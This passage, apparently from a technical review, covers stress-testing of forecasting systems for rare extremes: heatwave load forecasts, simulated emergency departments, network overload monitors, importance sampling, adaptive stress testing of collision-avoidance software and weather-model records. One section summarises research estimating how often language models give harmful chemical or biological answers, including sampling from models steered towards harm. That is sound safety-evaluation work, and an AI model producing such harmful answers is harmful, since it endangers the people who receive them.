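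Testing the two problems separately would show an error of 4.9 GW from the heat and none from the sensors, but together they cause an error of 16.9 GW. The heat changes both the input and the target, while the sensor fault changes only the input. Separating these two kinds of change, as Zhao and colleagues ask testers to do, shows that 12 of the 16.9 GW come from the frozen readings, so backup sensors would help this operator more than a better demand model.

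A difficulty score alone would hide much of this. If the tester defines the score as *h*/8 + *s*/0.5, which runs from 0 to 2, three cells of the table have a score of 1, but their errors are 0, 3.9 and 4.9 GW. This is a good reason to publish the parameters with the score, as the proposal requires.

The example is still too simple to describe a mechanism. The operator would have to model stations failing because of the heat, say above 40 °C, and the temperature rising and falling over several days.

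Choosing the target is harder because a real tester doesn't know what the load would be at 42 °C. If it levelled off at 72.4 GW, as in the earlier air-conditioner example, the forecast with working sensors would be 11.1 GW too high, and the one with half the stations frozen only 0.9 GW too low. Broken sensors would appear to improve the system. A tester therefore needs to run the scenario with more than one plausible target and check whether the conclusion holds.

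### Pretraining overlap and three objections

One reason to construct scenarios is that a large pretrained forecasting model may have memorized the test data, which often come from the same public repositories as its training data. Private test sets and cut-off dates help, but a test set that becomes public can enter the next model's training data. Zhao and colleagues argue that scenarios avoid this problem because, even if the training data included the base record, they did not include the versions that new parameters produce.

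The argument is weaker for scenarios that damage only the inputs, because the target stays the same as in the original record. A model that had memorised the record could reproduce the right answer despite the frozen sensors and look robust. Testers who use these scenarios still need base records that no developer has seen.

The paper also answers three objections. The first is that larger models will eventually have learned from enough storms and lockdowns to handle the next one. Zhao and colleagues reply that the next failure may be unlike any past one, and that success on past events can't show whether a model learned the mechanism or memorised the event. This is a good reason to test, but it doesn't establish how much additional data would help. FourCastNet, for example, forecast some intense Pacific storms even though the only strong cyclones in its training data came from other oceans.

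Other critics might prefer real events to invented scenarios. Zhao and colleagues answer that a scenario is realistic if it preserves the structure of a real failure, even if it never happened, and that developers of self-driving cars already test with generated scenarios. This is their weakest reply, because the evidence that a scenario has the right structure comes from the same scarce real events.

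The last objection is that developers will tune their models to the published parameters, raising scores without making the models more robust. The paper proposes keeping some combinations secret, such as a heatwave of a certain length with a certain share of failed sensors. It adds that developers also overfit to ordinary benchmarks, though less visibly. Even with secret combinations, a model could still learn to recognise patterns the failure operator produces, such as readings that freeze at exactly one value, so testers would need to vary the operator too.

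### A simulated emergency department

Delos Reyes and colleagues carried out a test of this general kind with their simulated emergency department. It is an agent-based model, in which many individuals follow rules and compete for shared resources. They wanted to find out whether their length-of-stay predictions would still work in a mass casualty incident. The test had six steps:

1. They took patients from the held-out part of MIMIC-IV, the public collection of records from the Boston hospital, and extracted the sequence and duration of each patient's tests and treatments.
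2. They set the simulated department's hourly arrivals, beds, clinicians, imaging equipment and workflow to values that matched the real one.
3. For each simulated arrival, they drew a real patient at random and copied that patient's details and sequence of care.
4. The simulation gave beds to the most urgent patients first and made everyone else wait. A patient's length of stay was the total of treatment and waiting, so it depended on how busy the department was.
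5. They simulated a four-day incident in which one of three conditions changed. Arrivals rose by 5% to 20%, the number of clinicians fell by 5% to 20%, or each laboratory test took 5 to 20 minutes longer. They ran each version 1,000 times.
6. They compared the simulated stays with the predictions of a random forest, a set of boosted trees and a small neural network.

The table gives the average results for the random forest. Stays of more than four hours count as long.

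| Condition | Long stays | Precision | Recall | Long stays missed, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6.6 |
| 20% more arrivals | 87% | 0.88 | 0.87 | 11.2 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 88% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| 20 more minutes per laboratory test | 89% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 10.7 |

The other two models followed the same pattern. With 20% more arrivals, missed long stays rose from 4.1 to 8.0 per 100 patients for the boosted trees and from 4.7 to 8.9 for the neural network.

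Precision improved in the surge even though the model missed more people. The model uses only patient data, so it flags about the same people in both conditions, but more of them have long stays in the surge. The following counts are rough estimates from the published figures.

| Per 100 patients | Normal | 20% more arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, long stay | 68 | 76 |
| Flagged, short stay (false alarm) | 17 | 10 |
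| Not flagged, long stay (missed) | 7 | 11 |
| Not flagged, short stay | 8 | 3 |

Longer waits turned about 12 short stays into long ones. The model had already flagged about seven of these patients, so those false alarms became correct predictions and precision rose. It had not flagged the other five, so they became misses. Recall fell because the model had flagged only about 60% of the newly delayed patients, compared with 91% of those who would have had a long stay anyway.

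The table also shows a problem that neither precision nor recall reveals. Among patients the model does not flag, fewer than half have a long stay under normal conditions, but about four in five do in the surge. A nurse who relied on the model to pick out quick cases would then usually be wrong. Flagging everybody would give a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1, so by these two measures the model had become almost useless.

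The simulated incident was mild. The records average about 130 arrivals a day, so a 20% rise adds about 26 patients over a whole day, whereas an explosion could bring that many within an hour. Missed long stays rose fairly steadily with each additional 5% of arrivals (6.6, 7.8, 9.2, 10.4 and 11.2 per 100), and the test ended without reaching a sudden breakdown.

The simulated patients were also ordinary patients. People from a collapsed building would have different injuries and vital signs, which could change the model's predictions and the outcomes. Delos Reyes and colleagues changed only one condition at a time, although an incident could bring more patients, fewer available staff and slower laboratories at once. A real hospital would also respond by calling in staff or sending people home early, which would shorten some stays.

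The paper acknowledges that no data from a real incident confirm its results. It cites extensive research linking crowding to longer stays, which supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence that a real surge would add five missed patients per 100 rather than two or twenty.

### Generated surges in a mobile network

In a disaster, mobile networks can fail because phones send too many of the signalling messages that connect them to the network and set up calls. Detailed signalling data are sensitive and expensive to collect, so an operator may monitor internet activity instead. *Diffusion-Based Stress Testing of Overload Monitoring for Resilient Emergency Cellular Networks* (Hussain, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a neural network that uses this activity to flag overloaded areas.

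They used records from Milan in 2013 and 2014, arranged in grids of 81 cells. To create overloads for training, they multiplied the internet activity in 40 cells by 43.3. For the stress test, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic data by removing noise step by step. They used it to generate normal traffic, then multiplied the internet activity by a random factor between 2 and 5.

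| Test | Alert threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of surge as in training | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| Generated surges | 0.5 | 0% |
| Generated surges | Best threshold, about 0.18 | 67% |
| Generated surges, after retraining | 0.5 | 86% |
| Generated surges, after retraining | Best threshold, about 0.33 | 99% |

In the second row, the monitor raised no alerts because its probabilities had fallen below the threshold. It still ranked the cells well, with an AUC of 0.886, so reporting only the AUC would have hidden the failure.

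The reported scores overstate how well the remedies work. Hussain and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same data on which they reported the scores, which an operator could not do during a disaster. They also retrained the monitor on surges from the same generator that produced the test surges, so the test resembled the training data, which was also the flaw in the original score of 99.9%. The 86% is an average over only three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

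"Stress test" also has an unusual meaning here, because the test surges were much smaller than the training surges, which made them less severe but harder to detect. The Milan records don't show when the network was overloaded, so the researchers labelled a cell as overloaded whenever they had multiplied its traffic. If the network could handle twice its normal traffic, a monitor that raised no alarm at that level would be correct but would be scored as having missed an overload.

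The diffusion model generated the normal traffic, and a simple multiplication turned it into a surge, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. The paper does not compare this method with multiplying real traffic by the same factors. The evidence that the surges are realistic is mixed. The generated surges were 3.6 standard deviations from normal internet activity, compared with 58.8 for the training surges, but by a second measure of distance they were further from normal traffic than the training surges were. Neither measure shows whether the generated surges resemble traffic in a disaster.

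A stress test needs to include ordinary cases. After retraining, a second monitor that also used calls and text messages had an F1 of 100% on surges alone but 67% when the test included normal traffic, because it raised false alarms.

### A simulated surge in intensive care staffing

The mobile-network test ends at the alert, but *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (Yang, Feelders and Siebes, 2026) also measures the effect on staffing. Its system predicts each patient's risk of needing drugs to raise blood pressure within 24 hours, then adds up these risks to decide how many nurses an intensive care unit should request. Nurses need two hours' notice and work for eight hours.

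After some smoothing and adjustment of the risks *pᵢ*, the system requests staff for a demand of

Σ *pᵢ* + 1.28 × √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

rounded up. The first part is the expected number of patients who deteriorate, and the second is a margin for bad luck. A reactive policy, by contrast, waits until demand has risen and then calls for nurses.

The researchers compared the policies on 24-hour samples of 30 patients each, drawn from real records. They also created a 96-hour surge in which many patients deteriorated together, and reported the shortage during 24 of those hours.

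| Nurse-hours | Reactive policy | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage, real records | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Excess staff, real records | 120.6 | 46.3 |
| Shortage, simulated surge | 35 | 24 |

On the real records, the reactive policy had slightly less shortage than the new system but far more idle staff. In the simulated surge, the new system had about a third less shortage because it began requesting nurses before demand peaked. That is plausible with a two-hour delay, but the comparison covers only a quarter of one surge. Another random draw might have given a different gap, whereas the results on real records are averages over 30 samples.

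The system's formula assumes that patients deteriorate independently, a weakness that matters most in a surge. Suppose 30 patients each have an adjusted risk of 20%. The number expected to deteriorate is 6, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the system plans for 9. If a common cause, such as an outbreak on the ward, gives each pair of patients a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to 5.7. Keeping the same margin in standard deviations would then require planning for 14.

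In another test, which may be more useful to hospitals, Yang and colleagues multiplied all the predicted risks by 0.7 to imitate a model whose calibration has drifted. The average shortage nearly doubled, from 16.6 to 30.3 nurse-hours. When they multiplied the risks by 1.3, the shortage fell to 14.5 nurse-hours and staffing costs rose by about a quarter, so understating risk is much more dangerous for this unit than overstating it.

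### Validating a simulator

A simulator that is accurate on ordinary days can still be wrong about a surge. Under normal conditions, the median stay in the simulated emergency department was 5.81 hours, compared with 5.85 in the real data. The real stay fell within the range of simulated stays for 79% of patients, but for only 63% in the second most urgent group.

Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers calibrated the department on data from the same hospital and took the simulated patients from the test set used for comparison. They also had to separate treatment from waiting, because the records show only when staff entered each activity. They shortened unusually long gaps between activities to a fixed limit and counted everything up to that limit as treatment. For an activity with a typical gap of 20 minutes and a typical deviation of 5, the limit is about 42 minutes.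 If patients usually wait 10 minutes for this activity, the simulator counts those minutes as treatment and then adds its own queueing time. Calibration can hide this error on ordinary days by giving the department more capacity, but the simulator might then underestimate how quickly queues grow during a surge.

A better check is whether the simulator responds correctly to a change in load. At an average of 130 arrivals a day, chance alone would produce a day with at least 20% more arrivals four or five times a year, even if patients arrived independently. A hospital could calibrate its simulator on ordinary days and then test whether it predicts lengths of stay on these busy days. Outside researchers can't easily do this with MIMIC-IV, because privacy protection obscures how crowded the department was. Four busy days in a row would be much rarer, so the hospital could also hold back data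 from a real epidemic wave for a final check.

When no suitable event exists, testers can build a second simulator with a different assumption, such as staff working faster when the queue is long. If a prediction model misses more patients in both simulators, the finding doesn't depend on that assumption.

In *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) recommend judging generated scenarios by their effect on decisions, using measures such as the size of the worst losses, the number of broken constraints and the decision regret, which is the additional cost of planning for the simulated conditions instead of the real ones. They argue that resemblance to past data is the wrong standard, since a stress scenario is supposed to differ from the past.

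Suppose a hospital assigns a penalty of 1 to each idle nurse and 9 to each missing nurse. The plan with the lowest expected penalty schedules enough nurses to meet demand 90% of the time. A simulator predicts an average demand of 20 nurses with a standard deviation of 3, so the hospital schedules 24. If the real average in an incident is 26 with the same standard deviation, it should have scheduled 30. The expected penalty is 22.5 with 24 nurses and 5.3 with 30, so the regret, the extra penalty from planning with the simulator's prediction, is about 17. A simulator could produce lifelike patients and still cause a large regret if it gets their number wrong.

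Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows the real conditions in advance, but testers can estimate it from later periods or from shared stress scenarios. Cheng and colleagues don't apply their standard in every example. They generate simulated power outages for ten counties around Atlanta and check only whether these resemble past outages, not whether a utility would plan better with them. They also warn that elaborate scenario generators are often unnecessary. If a decision depends mainly on an average or a percentile, resampling past data may work just as well and be easier to understand.

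### Choosing how severe to make a test

A useful series of tests starts at routine conditions and continues past the worst event on record, until the system fails or the scenario becomes physically impossible. The test of the Swiss river models, for example, went up to 1,000 millimetres of rain a day. Labelling each level with a physical quantity, such as millimetres of rain or arrivals per hour, is clearer than calling it a 500-year event based on 44 years of data.

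The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added condition. With five levels for each of its three conditions, the emergency department study could have tested 125 combinations, but it ran 13. Testers can prioritize combinations of changes that share a cause, such as more arrivals and slower laboratories, or use software that searches for the worst combinations.

The hospital also needs to decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. Suppose it accepts an average of no more than 10 missed long stays per 100 patients. The random forest passes with 10% more arrivals, at 9.2, and fails with 15% more, at 10.4. Even with 10% more arrivals, most individual runs gave between about 6 and 12, so a single incident could exceed the limit. The boosted trees pass at every level up to 20%, so the test has not yet found the surge at which they fail.

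## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Passing a series of tests, as the boosted trees did in the simulated emergency department, only sets an upper limit on how often a system fails, and that limit depends on the number of tests.

### What tests without failures prove

If a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

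(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the system could still fail in up to 3 of every 1,000 cases. To reduce the bound to one in a million, a tester needs 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 1,580 tests to reach the same bound as 1,000 tests without a failure.

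Test cases from extreme events are rarely independent. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 hourly load forecasts from 10 heatwaves, and the forecasts within each heatwave all succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is then 10, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested, so a thousand routine days without a failure put no limit on the failure rate during heatwaves.

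### Safety integrity levels

Industries that build safety-critical equipment set limits on how often it may fail. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the approximate limits for systems that operate only occasionally. The last column applies the 3/*n* bound.

| Level | Highest failure rate per use | Tests needed, with no failures |
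|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The strictest limit for aircraft systems is about one failure in a billion hours of operation. Showing that a system meets this limit through testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, so manufacturers also rely on design reviews and independent backups.

The levels apply to a whole safety function, which in a hospital includes nurses and doctors who can recognise sepsis without an alert. At the threshold of 14, the Epic sepsis model misses 40% of sepsis cases in Michigan. That is four times the limit for level 1 if every missed case counts as a failure, but the hospital as a whole may miss fewer. Lohn's main comparison has the same limitation. The best image classifiers of 2020 mislabelled more than one image in 100, far too many for most of these levels,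 but a wrong label does no harm if another part of the system catches it.

Lohn also argues that certifiers should grade AI by its performance outside the distribution of its training data. They would define degrees of unfamiliarity, from "near-distribution" to "very far", and set an acceptable failure rate for each, so that good results on routine cases would not hide failures on extreme ones. But the overall failure rate also depends on how common each kind of input is, as this invented example shows.

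| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Failure rate | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 0.01% | 99 |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 0.9% | 1% | 90 |
| Very unfamiliar | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |

The total is 489 failures per million. If very unfamiliar inputs made up 1% instead of 0.1%, the total would be about 3,190, with no change to the system. A tester can measure the failure rates with enough suitable cases, but can only guess what share of inputs in the next epidemic will be very unfamiliar.

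His experiments suggest that performance declines gradually. He blurred, darkened or partly covered 1,000 images at ten levels of severity, and the accuracy of five neural networks mostly fell steadily as severity increased. But an average over 1,000 images can fall smoothly even if the answer for each image switches abruptly from right to wrong. Other systems have sharper limits, such as the weather model that stopped intensifying storms when they were about as strong as the strongest cyclone in its training data. A certifier therefore can't assume that a small step outside the evaluation range will cause only a small loss of accuracy.

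### Importance sampling

With a simulator, testers can estimate a small failure rate without millions of tests. In importance sampling, they draw dangerous cases more often than these occur in reality, then give each case a weight that corrects for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability of case *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *Fᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

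where *Fᵢ* is 1 if the system fails on case *i* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose heatwaves occur on 1 day in 1,000, and a load forecast fails on 40% of those days and never on other days. The true failure rate is 0.0004 per day. A test on 1,000 days drawn at their natural frequency has a 67% chance of finding no failures.

The tester instead draws a heatwave day half the time. Each heatwave day gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Among 1,000 simulated days, about 500 are heatwave days and about 200 of those are failures, so the estimate is 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0004. Its standard error is about 6% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 625,000 days to be as precise.

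A poor choice of *q* can produce a precise-looking but wrong answer. Suppose the forecast also fails on half of all severely cold days, which make up 0.2% of days. The true failure rate is now 0.0014. A tester who expects failures only in hot weather draws heatwave days 99% of the time and other days 1% of the time. In 99 out of 100 such tests, no cold-weather failure appears, and the estimate is about 0.0004, less than a third of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 4%. In the remaining test, one cold-weather failure has a weight of almost 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.1, which is why the average over many tests is still correct.

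If the tester never draws cold days, even the average is wrong. A common precaution is to draw a substantial share of cases, perhaps half, at their natural frequency. This limits the weights. If the share is half, no case can have a weight above 2.

### Rare heatwaves from 400 simulations

Lancelin and colleagues' sampling method for heatwaves applies the same principle while the simulations are still running. They ran 400 simulations with a simplified climate model, each starting on 2 July, and looked for extreme heat in France or the US Midwest in the week from 1 August.

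Every five days, an AI weather model made 100 forecasts of the target week for each simulation. After an initial period to let the simulations diverge, the algorithm copied those with the hottest forecasts and stopped those with the coolest, keeping the total at 400 simulations. It changed the copies slightly so that they developed differently. Simulations descended from heavily copied ones counted for less in the final estimate, just as heatwave days did in the load example.

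The results matched those from 50,000 summers of ordinary simulation, even for heatwaves that occur once in tens of thousands of years. With 400 ordinary simulations, estimates were accurate only for heatwaves that occur at least once every 50 years or so. The method produced examples of a once-in-10,000-years heatwave with less than a hundredth of the usual computation. The reduction was smaller when the team measured the precision of the estimated probability. In France it reached a factor of 25, then fell to 10 for the rarest events, though Lancelin and colleagues suspect that chance explains the drop.

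A simpler version of the method copied the simulations that were already hottest. Current temperature is a poor guide to a heatwave weeks later, so the algorithm discarded many simulations that would have become extreme. Its estimates levelled off beyond a return period of about 100 years, wrongly implying that heatwaves could not get any hotter. Only the comparison with 50,000 ordinary simulations revealed the error, and most climate models need too much computing power for such a check. The estimated frequencies describe the simplified model's climate, and the study did not test how well they match those in the real climate.

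### Adaptive stress testing of collision-avoidance software

A developer who wants to fix a failure needs an example of it more than an estimate of its frequency. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the goal as maximising

*p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₖ | *s*ₖ)

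over all sequences that end in failure. Here *xₜ* is the disturbance at step *t*, such as an aircraft's turn, and *sₜ* is the state of the simulation at that step.

A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances and improves by trial and error. At each step, its score changes by the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more. Only sequences that end safely lose further points, in proportion to how far they were from failure. The algorithm can therefore learn from near misses before it finds a failure.

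The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the tests were meant to ensure that ACAS X was robust enough to replace the older system, TCAS. A failure meant two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The search controlled the simulator only through the seeds of its random number generators, so it needed no access to the software's internal workings.

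The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found no failures. Some three-aircraft failures happened because the software coordinates aircraft in pairs. All three aircraft received conflicting messages and then identical instructions, so they kept approaching each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

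The 18% overstates the failure rate because the search steered each encounter towards a collision. In separate simulations of almost 6 million encounters, the estimated rate was 1.7 per 10,000, about a thousand times lower. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 encounters had no possible failure or the search had missed it, so those encounters do not prove safety.

Experts also had to judge whether the failures were plausible. In some, a pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction or suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. The simulator made sudden manoeuvres too likely because it left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. ACAS X could guard against such cases by giving instructions sooner, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts.

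The most likely failure may also account for little of the total risk. If one failure sequence has a probability of one in a million per encounter, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 10 million, the others together cause a failure once in 1,000 encounters. Fixing only the sequence the search finds would barely change the failure rate.

The same method can compare two versions of a system by looking for cases where only one fails. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A hospital could run this kind of comparison before installing a new version of a triage model, because an update that improves average accuracy can still introduce new failures.

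A search for the most likely failure can also lead testers to combinations of moderate problems. Suppose an emergency department's software fails if arrivals rise by 40%, which happens on 1 day in 2,000. It also fails if arrivals rise by 15% on a day when the laboratory is slow. If arrivals rise by 15% on 1 day in 40, the laboratory is slow on 1 day in 10, and the two are independent, they coincide on 1 day in 400. The combination is five times as likely as the large surge, and more likely still if busy days slow the laboratory.

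### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test in finance starts with a bank's collapse and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The bank's managers then judge how plausible those events are and whether to hold more capital or reduce a particular risk. An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates the bank's losses. Starting from the collapse instead makes it harder for managers to choose only scenarios that the bank would survive.

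A grid operator can use the same approach. In the earlier example of a heatwave with frozen temperature sensors, the tester chose temperatures and calculated the forecast error. Suppose the operator has 6 GW of spare generating capacity and wants to know when the forecast falls short by more than that. Solving the same equations for temperature gives these limits:

| Weather stations with frozen readings | Temperature at which the shortfall exceeds 6 GW |
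|---|---|
| None | 42.7 °C |
| 25% | 39.4 °C |
| 50% | 37.6 °C |

The operator can now ask a weather service how likely each temperature is, and an engineer how likely it is that a quarter of the sensors will freeze. The calculation doesn't provide these probabilities. It also finds only failures that its equations describe, so it would not reveal that a heatwave might shut down power stations.

### Plausibility of an altered hurricane

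Hakim and Agrawal also started from the outcome they wanted when they turned a simulated Hurricane Fiona towards the US East Coast. They used a weather model that calculates how small changes in the starting conditions affect the forecast. At each of 1,000 steps, an algorithm adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the sum of three penalties. These measured how far the pressure field was from a deep storm at the target location, how much the starting conditions differed from the real ones, and how much artificial noise they contained. The first 200 or so steps moved the storm to the coast, and the rest mostly strengthened it.

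The storm's strength depended on the penalty for changing the starting conditions. Its central pressure fell to 919 hPa with the standard penalty, 950 hPa with a penalty ten times as large, and 896 hPa with no penalty. The researchers call the choice of penalty arbitrary, so 919 hPa is not an estimate of how strong such a storm could become.

They checked the storm's plausibility against weather balloon records. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough of cold air in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane. At a height of roughly 5.5 km, the coldest air in the altered trough was −22 °C. At two stations in Virginia, the record lows for the same date and time of day were −21 °C and −20 °C, although one station had recorded −23 °C two days earlier in the season. The trough was therefore close to the limit of past values, and the storm would also require a hurricane to arrive at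 the right moment.

The study doesn't give a probability for the storm. In 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting conditions, no storm came close to the altered Fiona. By the 3/*n* bound, random changes of that kind would produce such a storm less than 0.3% of the time, but real weather doesn't vary in exactly that way. An emergency planner can still use the storm to test a flood forecast or an evacuation plan, but an insurer would need an estimate of its frequency to price the risk.

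### Extreme value extrapolation

When no simulator is available, statisticians can estimate the frequency of extremes from the largest values in past records. Extreme value theory shows that, for many kinds of data, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is

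(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* sets the shape. If *ξ* is negative, the values have an upper limit. If it is positive, very large values are relatively common. At *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose a load forecast is off by more than 5 GW on 1 day in 100, and the error on those days averages 6 GW. The table shows how often the error would exceed 10 GW for three tail shapes with that average.

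| *ξ* | *σ* | Error above 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1 day in 778,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 day in 14,800 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 day in 5,800 |

With 50 recorded errors above 5 GW, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.14, which is too large to distinguish reliably between these shapes. Lancelin and colleagues had the same problem when they applied this method to 400 simulated summers. Its uncertainty range contained the true frequencies, but for heatwaves that occur about once in 10,000 years, that range was up to four times as wide as the one from their sampling method.

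The extrapolation also assumes that one stable process produces both the recorded values and the more extreme ones. Forecast errors that grow steadily with temperature may satisfy this assumption until sensors fail or the operator cuts off customers. After that, a different process produces the errors, and past records contain no information about their size.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

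A developer may test a language model on 1,000 requests and then release it to millions of people. Behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to appear in use, as Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict rare failures from small tests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

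A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same request. The method therefore starts with the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the model's first answer is harmless. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only 1 request in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* requests. The team assumed that for large *n*

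−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

and estimated *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁸ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of requests increases tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will produce the behaviour 1% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 will do so 10% of the time. But if the measured value at 1,000 were 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be only 1%, so the forecast depends heavily on a few measurements.

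Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The paper's introduction gives 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the requests did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

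Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. The main forecasts stopped at 90,000 requests, far below the billions that popular models handle, and the tested models are now several generations old.

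The method also assumes that requests after deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. It therefore suits a surge in which a medical chatbot gets many more messages of the usual kind. In an epidemic, patients would also describe new symptoms and ask different questions, and Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under such a shift.

Later research has focused on measuring the small probabilities that these forecasts need. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) replaces the fixed sentence with a judgement of the whole answer, and samples from a model steered towards harmful answers. This carries the same risk as in the load example, because steering towards one kind of harm may miss another. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically move computing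 effort to the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in failure, much as the heatwave method copied promising simulations. This avoids the need for a separate sampling model.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking each one into a product of larger conditional probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. A tester could estimate each step's probability from a few thousand samples, whereas direct sampling would need about 3 billion answers for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. The paper also argues that the usual error measures are unsuitable for such estimates. An estimate of zero for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has a tiny absolute error, yet a system handling a million requests a day would fail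 about ten times daily.

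## Scoring forecasts of extreme events

An unsuitable error measure can also make the worse of two forecasting systems look better. In 2026, several research teams tested whether AI or physics-based models better forecast record-breaking weather. They reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

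Conditions in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record if they were hotter, colder or windier than any in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017 for the same cell of a global grid and the same calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events was far smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells. An unusually mild January day can count as a heat record, since it is compared only with earlier Januaries.

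Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also forecast fewer records than occurred.

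HRES's errors depended much less on the margin. The preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), described them as nearly constant for both heat and cold. The published version describes only the cold errors this way and notes that HRES mildly underestimates heat records.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap at each location. FourCastNet showed a similar cap when researchers removed the strongest cyclones from its training data. KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) reports the team's advice that weather services run AI and physics-based models in parallel. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calls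 the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The main test in the April study measured errors only where a record had occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that the best strategy on such a test is to predict an extreme event every time, because the test doesn't count false alarms.

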